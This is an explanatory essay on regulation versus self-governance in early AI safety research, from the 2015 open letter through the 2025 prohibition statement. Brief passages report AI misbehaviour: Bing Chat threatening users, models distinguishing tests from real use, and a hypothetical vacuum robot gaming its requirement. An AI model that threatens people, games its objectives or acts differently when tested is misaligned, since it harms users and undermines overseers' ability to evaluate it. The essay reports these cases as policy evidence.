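# Government regulation, researcher self-governance and early AI safety research

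## What the question means and how a rule can affect research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent them from causing serious harm. It began as a very small field, and people soon argued about whether governments should regulate AI while the field was still small. In January 2015, leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for more safety research but not for regulation. Some people thought regulation would be premature and might damage the research. Others doubted that researchers and companies would restrain themselves without it.

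Regulation means rules that a public authority makes and backs with legal penalties or conditions on public money. Self-governance means rules that researchers or laboratories set for themselves and enforce, if at all, through reputation, peer pressure or contracts. Each term covers several different arrangements, and it is easy to argue for one arrangement with reasons that apply only to another.

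### The field around 2015

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, did almost all of the work. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them that year. It puts total spending at about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme. These numbers are rough, and they cover only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence (a danger to humanity's survival from machines far more capable than people). They leave out related work in ordinary computer science. The company figures are based on a guess of $300,000 per researcher, so a scientist who moved from a non-profit to Google DeepMind raised the total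 without necessarily doing more research.

At the end of 2016, MIRI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had perhaps a dozen people working on technical AI safety. MIRI had the largest group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had perhaps three or four full-time equivalents, most of them recent arrivals, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had around one each.

Most of their output was theory. The Oxford institute worked mainly on long-range strategic questions. MIRI followed a technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used in today's leading systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework to work in, according to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a set of notes by GiveWell, a charity evaluator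 that was then looking into AI. He suggested that about a dozen researchers go away together for a week or two to draft one, and expected useful results to take a few more years. Without a framework, researchers could hardly agree on a standard test of how safe a system was. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which tied the subject to practical problems in machine learning, came out only in 2016, and the *Timeline of AI safety* lists it as a landmark.

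Funders did not know what would turn out to matter either. Open Philanthropy, which funded some of the earliest academic projects, wrote of a 2015 grant that it was too early to have confident expectations about research directions. It thought the biggest risk was that the work would contribute nothing useful. It also saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to "counterproductive regulation", though on balance it expected its grant to make such regulation less likely.

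### What "regulating AI" can mean

Public debate uses the single name "artificial intelligence" for activities that have little in common. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* groups AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology in this respect, and warns that a rule defined by such a name is likely to cover too much or too little. The term "AI regulation" itself refers to at least four kinds of rule.

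A government can regulate research itself by forbidding an experiment or requiring approval beforehand, as many countries do for experiments on human subjects. In 2015, such a rule would have applied directly to the handful of people described above.

Rules on training large models work differently. They usually apply above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation below which a developer owes nothing. A university group rarely gets near such a threshold. The rule binds frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and it reaches outside safety researchers through whatever those companies then do. (Safety researchers on a frontier developer's own staff feel it sooner.)

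Product rules apply to systems that a company sells or releases, not to experiments inside the laboratory. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes rules on model development from rules on deployed systems, and argues that regulators lack information about both.

Conditions on public funding bind only the people who take the money, but they can still be powerful. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts programme design and proposal review among society's strongest controls over science, and observes that privately funded researchers often follow the public agencies' lead. This is less obviously true of AI, where companies pay for the largest experiments and have their own reasons for running them.

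Governments can also influence companies without ordering them to do anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of encouraging insurance, so that careless companies pay higher premiums. Someone can oppose licences for experiments and favour safety tests for products without contradiction. Anyone who argues that "regulation" would stifle a young field therefore needs to specify which of these rules would do so.

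### Who governs whom in self-governance

An individual researcher can decline a project, hold back a paper or warn colleagues. Conscience and reputation enforce these decisions, which place no burden on anyone else. But they cover only one person's work, and if the result is valuable, someone else will probably produce it.

Scientific bodies such as academies, journals and conferences can refuse to publish or present work that breaks their rules, which matters to people whose careers depend on publication. The best argument for trusting these bodies is that researchers in a young specialty know one another and understand the work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this argument about biology and physics, where small, closely connected networks let experts discuss risks without much inflammatory rhetoric. AI looked less suited to self-governance in 2014. Russell told GiveWell that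 the international community was large but fragmented, that no single organisation offered definitive guidelines, and that some colleagues took talk of risk as an attack on the field.

A company has much firmer control over its staff and models than a journal does over its authors. It can write a rule into employment contracts and stop a project the same day. But it stands to lose money by doing so, and Russell was already describing gains of billions of dollars from marginal improvements in algorithms. The argument from small, collegial networks therefore does not apply to companies, nor the argument from firm control to journals.

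Companies also decide what outsiders get to learn. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft web assistant that sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the behaviour but never published a report on its cause, and nothing required it to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law.

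### Four channels from a rule to research

A rule can affect safety research by changing its cost, researchers' access to systems, their funding, or the demand for their results. Company policies and conference rules can affect research in the same ways as statutes. Each of these changes can help or hinder the research.

**Cost.** *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* notes that research takes staff, computing power, equipment and office space. A licence adds to these costs because someone has to fill in the forms, pay a lawyer and wait for an answer. Suppose compliance costs $100,000 a year. That would have been nearly 6% of MIRI's budget in 2016, but a negligible share of Google's. Rules can also lower costs. If the law makes every developer report accidents in a common format, a researcher who studies accidents no longer has to piece them together from news stories.

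**Access.** According to Casper and colleagues, researchers could get the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems before 2020, but developers have since become more selective about what they share. A law could widen access by requiring developers to open their models to qualified outside testers before release. It could also reduce access by making developers liable for anything outsiders do with a model, because the cheapest response would be to keep them out.

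**Funding.** A statute can set up a research fund, or charge developers a levy and spend the proceeds on safety work. It can also cut off money by accident. If a public agency stops funding experiments that make AI systems deceptive, it also cuts off safety researchers who build deceptive systems to learn how to detect them. This danger was probably slight in 2014 because the field had so little public money to lose. Russell thought the main American science funders were unlikely to support the work until a technical framework existed.

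**Demand.** A duty to test creates customers for tests. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, mentions risk management frameworks under which developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a new model. Someone then has to work out what would count as evidence, and developers have a reason to pay for that work. But if a rule prescribes a fixed list of tests, demand for new ones can disappear, because a developer can pass the listed tests and ignore any better ones that researchers invent later. Such a list can quickly become outdated, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

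The same rule often both hinders and encourages safety research. A licence that depends on passing safety tests takes up an academic group's time and money, but it also gives every large company a reason to want that group's work. Which effect is larger depends on who needs the licence, whether small projects are exempt, who designs the tests, and how old the field is. In 2015, a duty to test would have created demand for tests that hardly anyone could supply. That demand might have drawn in money and people to invent real tests, or it might have produced paperwork that merely looked like testing.

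Chilling effects and regulatory capture are two kinds of damage that often come up in this debate. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful research because they fear legal trouble or cost. It is hard to measure because the evidence would be papers that nobody wrote. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should restrain. For example, a large company may support an expensive licence because its smaller rivals cannot afford one.

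### The Collingridge dilemma

Arguments about when to regulate a new technology often go back to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that people can easily steer a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, steering it has become slow and expensive. His best-known sentence on the subject, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes, begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

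A young technology's effects are hard to foresee because the technology keeps changing, and many of them appear only after large numbers of people have rearranged their habits around it. It becomes hard to control because it meanwhile acquires manufacturers, employees and customers who have an interest in keeping it as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, millions of which were polluting the air before anyone began to clean them up. The article also treats this as evidence that the dilemma is not hopeless. Cars were eventually controlled, partly because their exhaust is physical and measurable.

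People who want early rules for AI rely on the second half. They argue that if control gets harder every year, governments should act while it is still easy. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post critical of the idea, reports that one commentator was already urging regulation of AI "early and often" in 2014. Supporters can also point to the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A legislature that needs several years to pass a law has to start early.

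People who want to wait argue that if nobody can foresee the harms, a lawmaker who writes rules against them is guessing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification" more often than not. The 2018 post says that advocates of early control seldom supply a detailed plan, and that societies have generally adapted to new technology and will "muddle through" again.

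The dilemma by itself favours neither side. The two sides disagree about which would be harder to undo, a bad rule or a bad technology. Bengio and colleagues describe the choice for AI similarly and call it the "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

Collingridge proposed a response to his dilemma, although Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than they discuss the rest of his work. He advised choosing options that people can correct quickly and cheaply, keeping alternatives alive, and watching continually for mistakes. He was writing about technologies, but the advice also applies quite well to laws. For example, a rule with an expiry date is easier to correct than one that an industry has spent ten years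 building its business around. He was also wary of leaving the judgement to scientific experts, who he thought tended towards optimism and served the large organisations that commissioned their work. The same concern applies to leaving oversight of AI to the companies' own scientists, or to a regulator that relies on them.

Safety research supplies some of the knowledge that regulators lack early on, so a rule that slows or speeds up this research changes how long it takes to learn enough to regulate well. Casper and colleagues build on this point to propose that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and deliberate about risks. They argue that insisting on strong evidence before making any rule can prevent the evidence from appearing. Their argument is strongest for rules that produce information, such as a duty to document a model or disclose an accident.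 It gives much less support to a licence or a ban, and even a duty to disclose takes time from whoever has to write the disclosure.

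## The 2015 open letter and what followed from it

The letter came out of a private conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute was a volunteer-run non-profit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology. About 80 people attended. The scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell, so people who built AI systems helped plan the meeting. The organisers barred reporters and asked guests not to repeat anyone's remarks without permission.

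According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the first morning included a talk on AI and the law, and the last session covered the legal framework for autonomous systems. That session's topics included how legislation could best protect both consumers and the AI industry, and who should be liable when something goes wrong. Google's general counsel sat on the panel. The topics mostly concern products in use, and the programme contains nothing about licences or permits for research.

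Accounts of who wrote the letter differ a little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) credits the institute's founders and Russell, working with other AI researchers. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* credits Russell with drafting the letter and signing it first. Both can be true if Russell wrote the text for a project he shared with the founders. Conn (2015) recalls in *2015*, the institute's review of its year, that essentially everyone at the conference had signed by the end.

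The letter was public by 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reproduces the text under that date and reports more than 70 signatories. The institute's own web page for the letter gives a misleading date of 28 October 2015. The number of signatures has since grown to 11,251.

The early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) matter more than the total number. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning, and all three DeepMind founders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and several MIRI researchers also signed. Elon Musk was the 37th to sign. Some AI researchers had taken talk of risk as an attack on their field, but now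 many of its leaders had signed the same letter as the people who worried most about the risks.

They could do so partly because the letter required so little. The first two of its four paragraphs describe recent progress in AI and its potential benefits. The third recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and includes the line newspapers often quoted: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The fourth calls such research important and timely. The letter does not mention governments, and the word "law" appears once, in a list of disciplines that the research would draw on.

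The signatories made no commitments of their own either, setting no rules for their work and creating no body to oversee it. The letter was an appeal for research and, implicitly, for money, rather than an early case of self-governance that later succeeded or failed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the institute's president, complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) that within a day journalists were calling it "apocalyptic". He compared the research to fire extinguishers and fire safety codes, which people developed after they had learned to make fire. Fire codes are a form of regulation, so he put research first without ruling out rules.

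### Law as a research question

The document attached to the letter later appeared as the paper *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). It divides the near-term work into economics, law and ethics, and computer science, then adds a set of longer-term technical problems. The legal part consists almost entirely of questions.

The first legal question in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is about liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and get no thanks for the 20,000 lives saved. The paper asks what legal framework would let society have the safer cars. Its concern is that existing law could discourage a technology that saves lives, which is almost the opposite of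 the concern that AI lacks regulation. The paper also asks whether courts should treat AI under existing internet law or separately. It mentions legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission as one way for a government to get expert advice, but neither endorses nor rejects it.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document that accompanied the letter, asks whether autonomy in weapons could be defined precisely enough for a ban, and whether a ban could be enforced. It also raises questions about privacy, ethical trade-offs made by machines, and the role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI.

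The paper then asks which public policies in general are worth studying and what criteria people should use to judge them. It suggests six criteria, without ranking them. A good policy would reduce risk, avoid "stifling desirable technology development", and adapt to changing circumstances. People could check and enforce compliance with it, and governments could realistically adopt it. The paper also states that appropriate policies can let society enjoy AI's benefits while keeping its risks small.

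This gives little support to anyone who wants to cite the 2015 signatories as opponents of regulation. The list includes fear of stifling innovation, but also enforceability and risk reduction. The authors evidently thought that nobody yet knew which rules would work. They put responsibility on their own profession, writing that it is "the duty of AI researchers" to make sure AI's impact is beneficial, but did not explain what should happen when a researcher neglects that duty.

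The technical part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives a better argument for doing research before writing certain rules. It splits robustness into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure those requirements are the right ones. Security means keeping out attackers, and control means letting people correct a system that is already running.

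A proof of safety takes the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". It can fail to protect anyone if the real world doesn't satisfy φ, or if ψ is a bad description of what people want. The paper's example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this requirement by repeatedly dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. A better requirement would refer to the cleanliness of the floor. But nobody can prove that a requirement captures "beneficial", because there is no formal definition to check it against.

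If a legislature in 2015 had demanded proof of safety before any advanced system went on sale, a developer could have supplied a valid proof that its system met the wrong requirement. The rule would have created demand for verification without solving the harder problem of validity. This objection applies only to rules that require a guarantee. A developer could comply with a duty to report accidents or allow inspections without solving either problem.

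Russell and colleagues argued that the probability of human-level AI arriving soon was not negligible, though they did not claim it was likely. They thought this was enough to justify a modest investment in safety, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. This reasoning supports a research budget well but an expensive licensing system much less well, since the right premium depends on how likely the fire is.

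### What the money bought

Musk pledged $10 million to the institute soon after the conference. CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that most of it would pay for technical research and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. The institute's first call for proposals offered about $6 million of the money, and nearly 300 teams applied.

On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning projects, roughly one applicant in eight, and a total of $7 million. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), the funding covered three years and the largest award was $1.5 million. The final total may have been slightly lower, since the Future of Life Institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts it at $6.5 million.

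The programme's $7 million, spread over three years, came to about $2.3 million a year. The field's two main organisations had spent $1.75 million between them in 2014. One donor and one foundation had added more per year than the core of the field had been spending, while no government had done anything. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's relative size, because some of the new money went to economics, law and weapons policy.

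Three of the projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, developed ways for AI systems to learn what people want by observing their behaviour. A team at Carnegie Mellon worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. MIRI received a grant for its theoretical work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Oxford and Cambridge received one for a joint centre for AI policy research. Other awards were small. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her group received $49,310 for a year's work, which together with a smaller grant from Oxford paid for one part-time researcher. This was enough to sustain the group, which later produced the field's early spending estimates.

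Private money came with its own rules, some of which caused problems. Musk's donation had to be paid out in equal instalments of $2 million a year, which made it nearly impossible to spend the whole budget if the panel chose any one- or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's money relieved this problem. Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads, and some applicants did not know whether they should negotiate this with their institution. The organisers also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance.

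Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the application was long and the likely grant small. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, which in hindsight was an unfortunate gap. Paperwork is a common objection to government regulation, but here a charity's application process may have put researchers off too.

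It is hard to say how much the grants achieved. Open Philanthropy reviewed them in April 2017, a year and a half into the projects, and found the effect "somewhat difficult to assess" because the main aim had been to help a field grow. Open Philanthropy had an interest in the outcome, which it disclosed. It had paid for part of the programme, and Daniel Dewey, by then its programme officer for AI risk, had helped the institute run the competition and had co-written the priorities paper. There was no comparison group, and Open Philanthropy had thought from the beginning that some winners would have found money elsewhere.

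We can learn more from the applications than from the assessment. Nearly 300 teams submitted proposals, though even at the end of 2016 the four leading organisations had only about a dozen people working on technical AI safety. Not all the teams were serious candidates, and Open Philanthropy found noticeably fewer very strong first-round proposals than it had expected from the institute's figures. But a lack of money was clearly holding some researchers back, and that could be fixed without a law.

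### Whether to bring in governments

While the institute was sorting applications, two people who both took the long-term danger seriously gave opposite advice about governments.

Sam Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, a blog post of March 2015, argued that the United States and every other country should regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence". Altman then ran Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and he helped to found OpenAI at the end of the year. He believed that governments generally over-regulated technology and that superhuman AI was probably decades away. But he thought that human survival was a good enough reason for an exception. He wanted a new agency, because in his view the American government had lost the trust of the technology industry. He had five proposals for what regulation should do:

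1. Watch progress. Officials would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a very powerful system or using one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
2. Require safeguards during development. Past a certain point, work might have to take place on computers cut off from any network. A person might have to approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and outsiders might review parts of the code.
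3. Require the first superhuman system to follow built-in rules. It must not harm humanity, it should detect other such systems without acting against them, and it should otherwise leave the world alone.
4. Give plenty of research funding to groups that comply, especially those doing safety research.
5. Work out a longer-term plan for people to live safely alongside such machines, possibly by merging with them.

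Altman admitted that the list was vague. He expected the safeguards to stop only accidents, and he wrote that nobody knew how to implement the built-in rules. Until someone worked that out, the third proposal would have been either an effective ban on superhuman AI or a rule that companies pretended to meet. He therefore called for intensive research to start at once.

The first and fourth proposals hold up better. Showing a regulator what a system can do requires no new science, and it would have given officials, though not outside researchers, information about the leading systems. The funding proposal would have rewarded groups that followed the rules with money that others did not get. To qualify, a small safety group would have had to comply with rules designed for the builders of superhuman AI, but those rules would have restricted almost nothing it did.

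Altman expected the law to work mainly through investors, because venture funds and large companies do not want to break major laws and would refuse to fund work that did. He answered the objection that other countries would overtake the United States by arguing that a little regulation would not cancel out its large lead in talent. He gave no figures, and his answer leaves open how much regulation would be too much.

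In May 2015, The Register's interview with Bostrom, *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising*, reported that he thought it premature to involve governments in international symposiums or global treaties. The wording is the reporter's and covers international diplomacy, so it does not show what Bostrom thought of a domestic agency such as Altman's. Bostrom did not want AI research to stop, but he first wanted research on the control problem, meaning how to make sure that a very intelligent machine does what its makers intend.

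Bostrom reasoned that three more people or another million dollars would make a noticeable difference to a field as neglected as the control problem, but he could not see how they would do so for world peace. This is a sound argument about how a donor should spend a million dollars. It is a much weaker guide to what a legislature should do, because a legislature's time and authority do not come out of the research budget. Bostrom did engage with governments too. According to Conn's review, he discussed AI safety before British members of parliament that September, and in October he and Tegmark had an invitation to speak at a United Nations event.

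Altman and Bostrom agreed that the control problem needed far more research and that nobody could yet solve it, but they disagreed about whether a government could be useful before it was solved. Altman's proposals suggest that this depends on the rule. Doing the research first, as Bostrom wanted, makes sense for Altman's second and third proposals, which needed research that did not exist. It gives no reason to delay the first proposal, and the fourth was a way to fund the research that Bostrom wanted.

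### A ban on autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the institute published another letter, which, unlike the January one, asked for law. Russell had the idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He and the computer scientist Toby Walsh presented it on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". A copy circulated by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives a total of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers in AI and robotics. Musk, LeCun, Norvig, Horvitz and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed both letters.

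The signatories' case for the ban was mostly about war. They argued that autonomous weapons would need no rare or expensive materials, so once a major power developed them, they would become cheap and spread everywhere, including to terrorists and dictators. The signatories thought such weapons were years, not decades, away, which made the issue more urgent than superhuman AI.

The letter also argued that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and did not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash against AI. On this view, a ban protects research because it preserves the public goodwill that funding depends on. The letter pointed to chemists and biologists, who had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Their support shows that scientists can welcome a ban close to their own work, but the letter gave no evidence that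 the treaties had benefited chemistry or biology.

The January priorities paper had listed as open questions whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and whether anyone could enforce it. Those questions were still open six months later, when the signatories called for a ban. They gave examples of what it would cover, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people matching a description, and of what it would not, such as cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. They did not say what "meaningful human control" required.

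The leading researchers of 2015 did not object in principle to legal limits on AI. They would support a ban on one military use, which most of them had no wish to work on, but they had not asked anyone to restrict their own kind of research.

### From research to prohibition

In March 2023, after OpenAI had released the large language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". By early May it had 27,565 signatures.

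The letter explains fairly clearly why the institute had changed its approach. It quotes the call for careful planning in the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, and says that no such planning was happening. It describes laboratories as being in an "out-of-control race" and says that decisions of this size should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". In 2015 the leaders of some of those laboratories had been on the institute's organising committee.

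Even so, the proposal left the laboratories to write shared safety protocols with independent experts during the six months, and outside experts would then audit the protocols. Governments were to create new regulators, track large computing resources, establish liability for harm, and fund technical safety research. The last item repeated the 2015 letter's request for safety research, this time as a call for public funding.

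The pause would have covered very little research directly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stress that it was not a ban on AI research and development in general. Almost no university group could afford to train a model larger than GPT-4. Safety researchers could have kept studying existing models, but they would have had to wait for evidence about stronger ones. The laboratories did not pause, and no government required them to.

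On 22 October 2025 the institute went further still, with a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 134,000 people have signed.

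Under such a prohibition, the resumption of development would depend on safety research, creating more demand for its results than any earlier proposal. Companies that wanted to resume would also put heavy pressure on researchers to conclude that it was safe. The statement does not explain who would judge whether a consensus existed. Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is generous, since the statement calls for a "prohibition", although the ban would have conditions for ending. The commentator Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought that any reasonable version would barely affect AI development over the next few years. That holds only if nobody gets close to superintelligence in that time.

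Some of the best-known signatories of the January 2015 letter also supported all of the institute's later appeals, and others did not. In the table, "not listed" means that the institute did not name the person among the prominent signatories.

| Signed in January 2015 | Pause letter, 2023 | Prohibition statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
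| Steve Wozniak | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Not listed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not listed | Signed |
| Nick Bostrom | Not listed | Not listed |
| Demis Hassabis | Not listed | Not listed |
| Yann LeCun | Not listed | Not listed |

Hinton's position changed the most between the two dates. He left Google in May 2023. Later that month he and Bengio also signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported, and LeCun did not. Whether people worked for a company that a halt would affect seems to explain only part of who supported one. It fits Hinton and the absence of Hassabis, who still ran DeepMind, but it fits Musk less well, since he had companies of his own when he signed the pause letter. LeCun disagreed about the danger. He and Hassabis had both been willing to ban autonomous weapons in 2015, but neither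 appears among the prominent supporters of a halt to their own laboratories' work.

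## The dispute of 2016 and 2017 over regulating AI research

Altman and Bostrom disagreed in 2015 about whether governments could do anything useful before researchers knew how to control advanced AI. Over the next two years, expert panels, lawyers, company heads and many AI researchers joined the argument. Most of them argued about AI research or AI products in general, and mentioned safety research mainly as something a bad rule might damage.

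### The Stanford panel and the White House

The best-known statement against a general AI law comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The study is a Stanford University project that plans to assess the field every five years for at least a century. Its first panel, 17 members from universities and companies, agreed that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided" because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one use to another.

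The panel expected various industries to need their own rules for software that uses AI, and it wanted the government to have enough expertise to write them. One member, Ryan Calo, had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission two years earlier. The panel acknowledged that a body setting AI standards across industries could be tempting, but advised against regulating that broadly.

The panel warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear, the resulting mistakes would slow AI down or "drive it underground", and so impede work on safety, but it gave no example of this happening. Its evidence about regulation came from a study of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. Companies in Spain and France, under strict and detailed rules, concentrated on avoiding fines. Companies in the United States and Germany, which faced vaguer goals but tough transparency requirements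 and real enforcement, hired professional privacy staff and consulted outsiders. If the comparison carries over to AI, it is evidence against detailed rulebooks and for a legal duty to disclose, though five countries are too few to show much more than that.

The panel also thought existing law was already hindering researchers. Academics and journalists could not be sure whether American hacking and copyright laws allowed them to take apart and examine a company's AI system. Although the panel advised against a general law, it asked the government to remove such obstacles and called for more public and private funding for research on AI's effects on society.

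A month later the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council summarised the 161 responses to a White House request for public comments, whose general view was that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". This was the opinion of people who had chosen to write in, not official policy. The council's own advice dealt with products such as cars and drones, for which it wanted agencies to start from existing rules and adapt them if necessary. Still, the robotics site Robohub was right to conclude, in *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), that the administration was not pushing for broad regulation.

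The council expected AI with general human abilities to be at least decades away. It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It said officials should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research. The argument is convenient because the government would not have to decide who is right. But it fails if any measure is worth taking only when the fears are justified, and Altman had already suggested several such measures.

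The American government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The council took safety seriously enough to reproduce the list of problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author had spoken at one of the council's workshops. It recommended more basic research and a more mature field of safety engineering, but did not say how much to spend on either.

### Scherer's certification agency

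Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, agreed that AI would be unusually hard to regulate but still proposed an agency to do it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) describes AI research as potentially discreet, discrete, diffuse and opaque. It needs little physical infrastructure, so it is easy to hide. People in different countries can design the parts of a system separately, without coordinating. An outsider who examines the finished system may not see what is dangerous about it. But Scherer also observed that large corporations were doing more and more of the work, and he thought this made effective regulation possible.

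Under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act, the agency would certify AI systems as safe, but companies could sell a system without a certificate. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove in court that its makers or operators had been negligent, but someone harmed by an uncertified system would not, and could recover the full amount from any company in the chain of development and sale. If an uncertified system did $1 million of damage and its maker went bankrupt, the victim could collect the whole million from a firm that had supplied one component, and that firm would have to recover what it could from the others.

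To protect research, Scherer proposed letting developers test uncertified systems in secure environments without facing this stricter liability, so the direct cost to a laboratory would be small. Companies selling AI systems would have a financial reason to pay for evidence of safety, which would create demand for safety research. The agency would also publish a report whenever someone won a negligence case over the design of a certified system, much as American investigators do after aviation accidents.

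The certificate is the weak point because in 2016 nobody had a good test for whether an advanced AI system was safe. The agency might have approved systems on poor evidence and thereby reduced their makers' liability. Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent against the largest harms, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Scherer acknowledged that rules that apply only after harm occurs might be ineffective against a catastrophic risk.

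### The Etzionis, Musk and the governors

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, opposed any general restriction. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, they quoted the Stanford panel with approval. They argued that machines have no goals of their own, however clever they become, and that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, because AI already helped to detect cancer and find survivors of disasters. They considered superintelligence too speculative to justify "governmental or even self-imposed controls" across the board, which also rules out self-governance that involves slowing down.

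The Etzionis did support an international pause on autonomous weapons. They also wanted researchers to develop "AI Guardians", programs that would watch other AI systems and keep them within set limits, because people could not follow what those systems were doing or react fast enough. This was an ambitious proposal for safety research, but they did not explain who would pay for it or why a company would install a guardian that made its product slower.

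On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports that Musk wanted regulators to make every company pause and check that its work was safe. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, replied that he still did not understand what kind of regulation Musk wanted, beyond slowing down. Musk answered that the government should first set up an agency to understand the situation and then write rules to protect public safety.

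The exchange appears in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* (Hagemann, 2017), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. Hagemann accused Musk of wanting strict, pre-emptive regulation. That fairly describes the pause, but not an agency whose first job is to find out what is going on.

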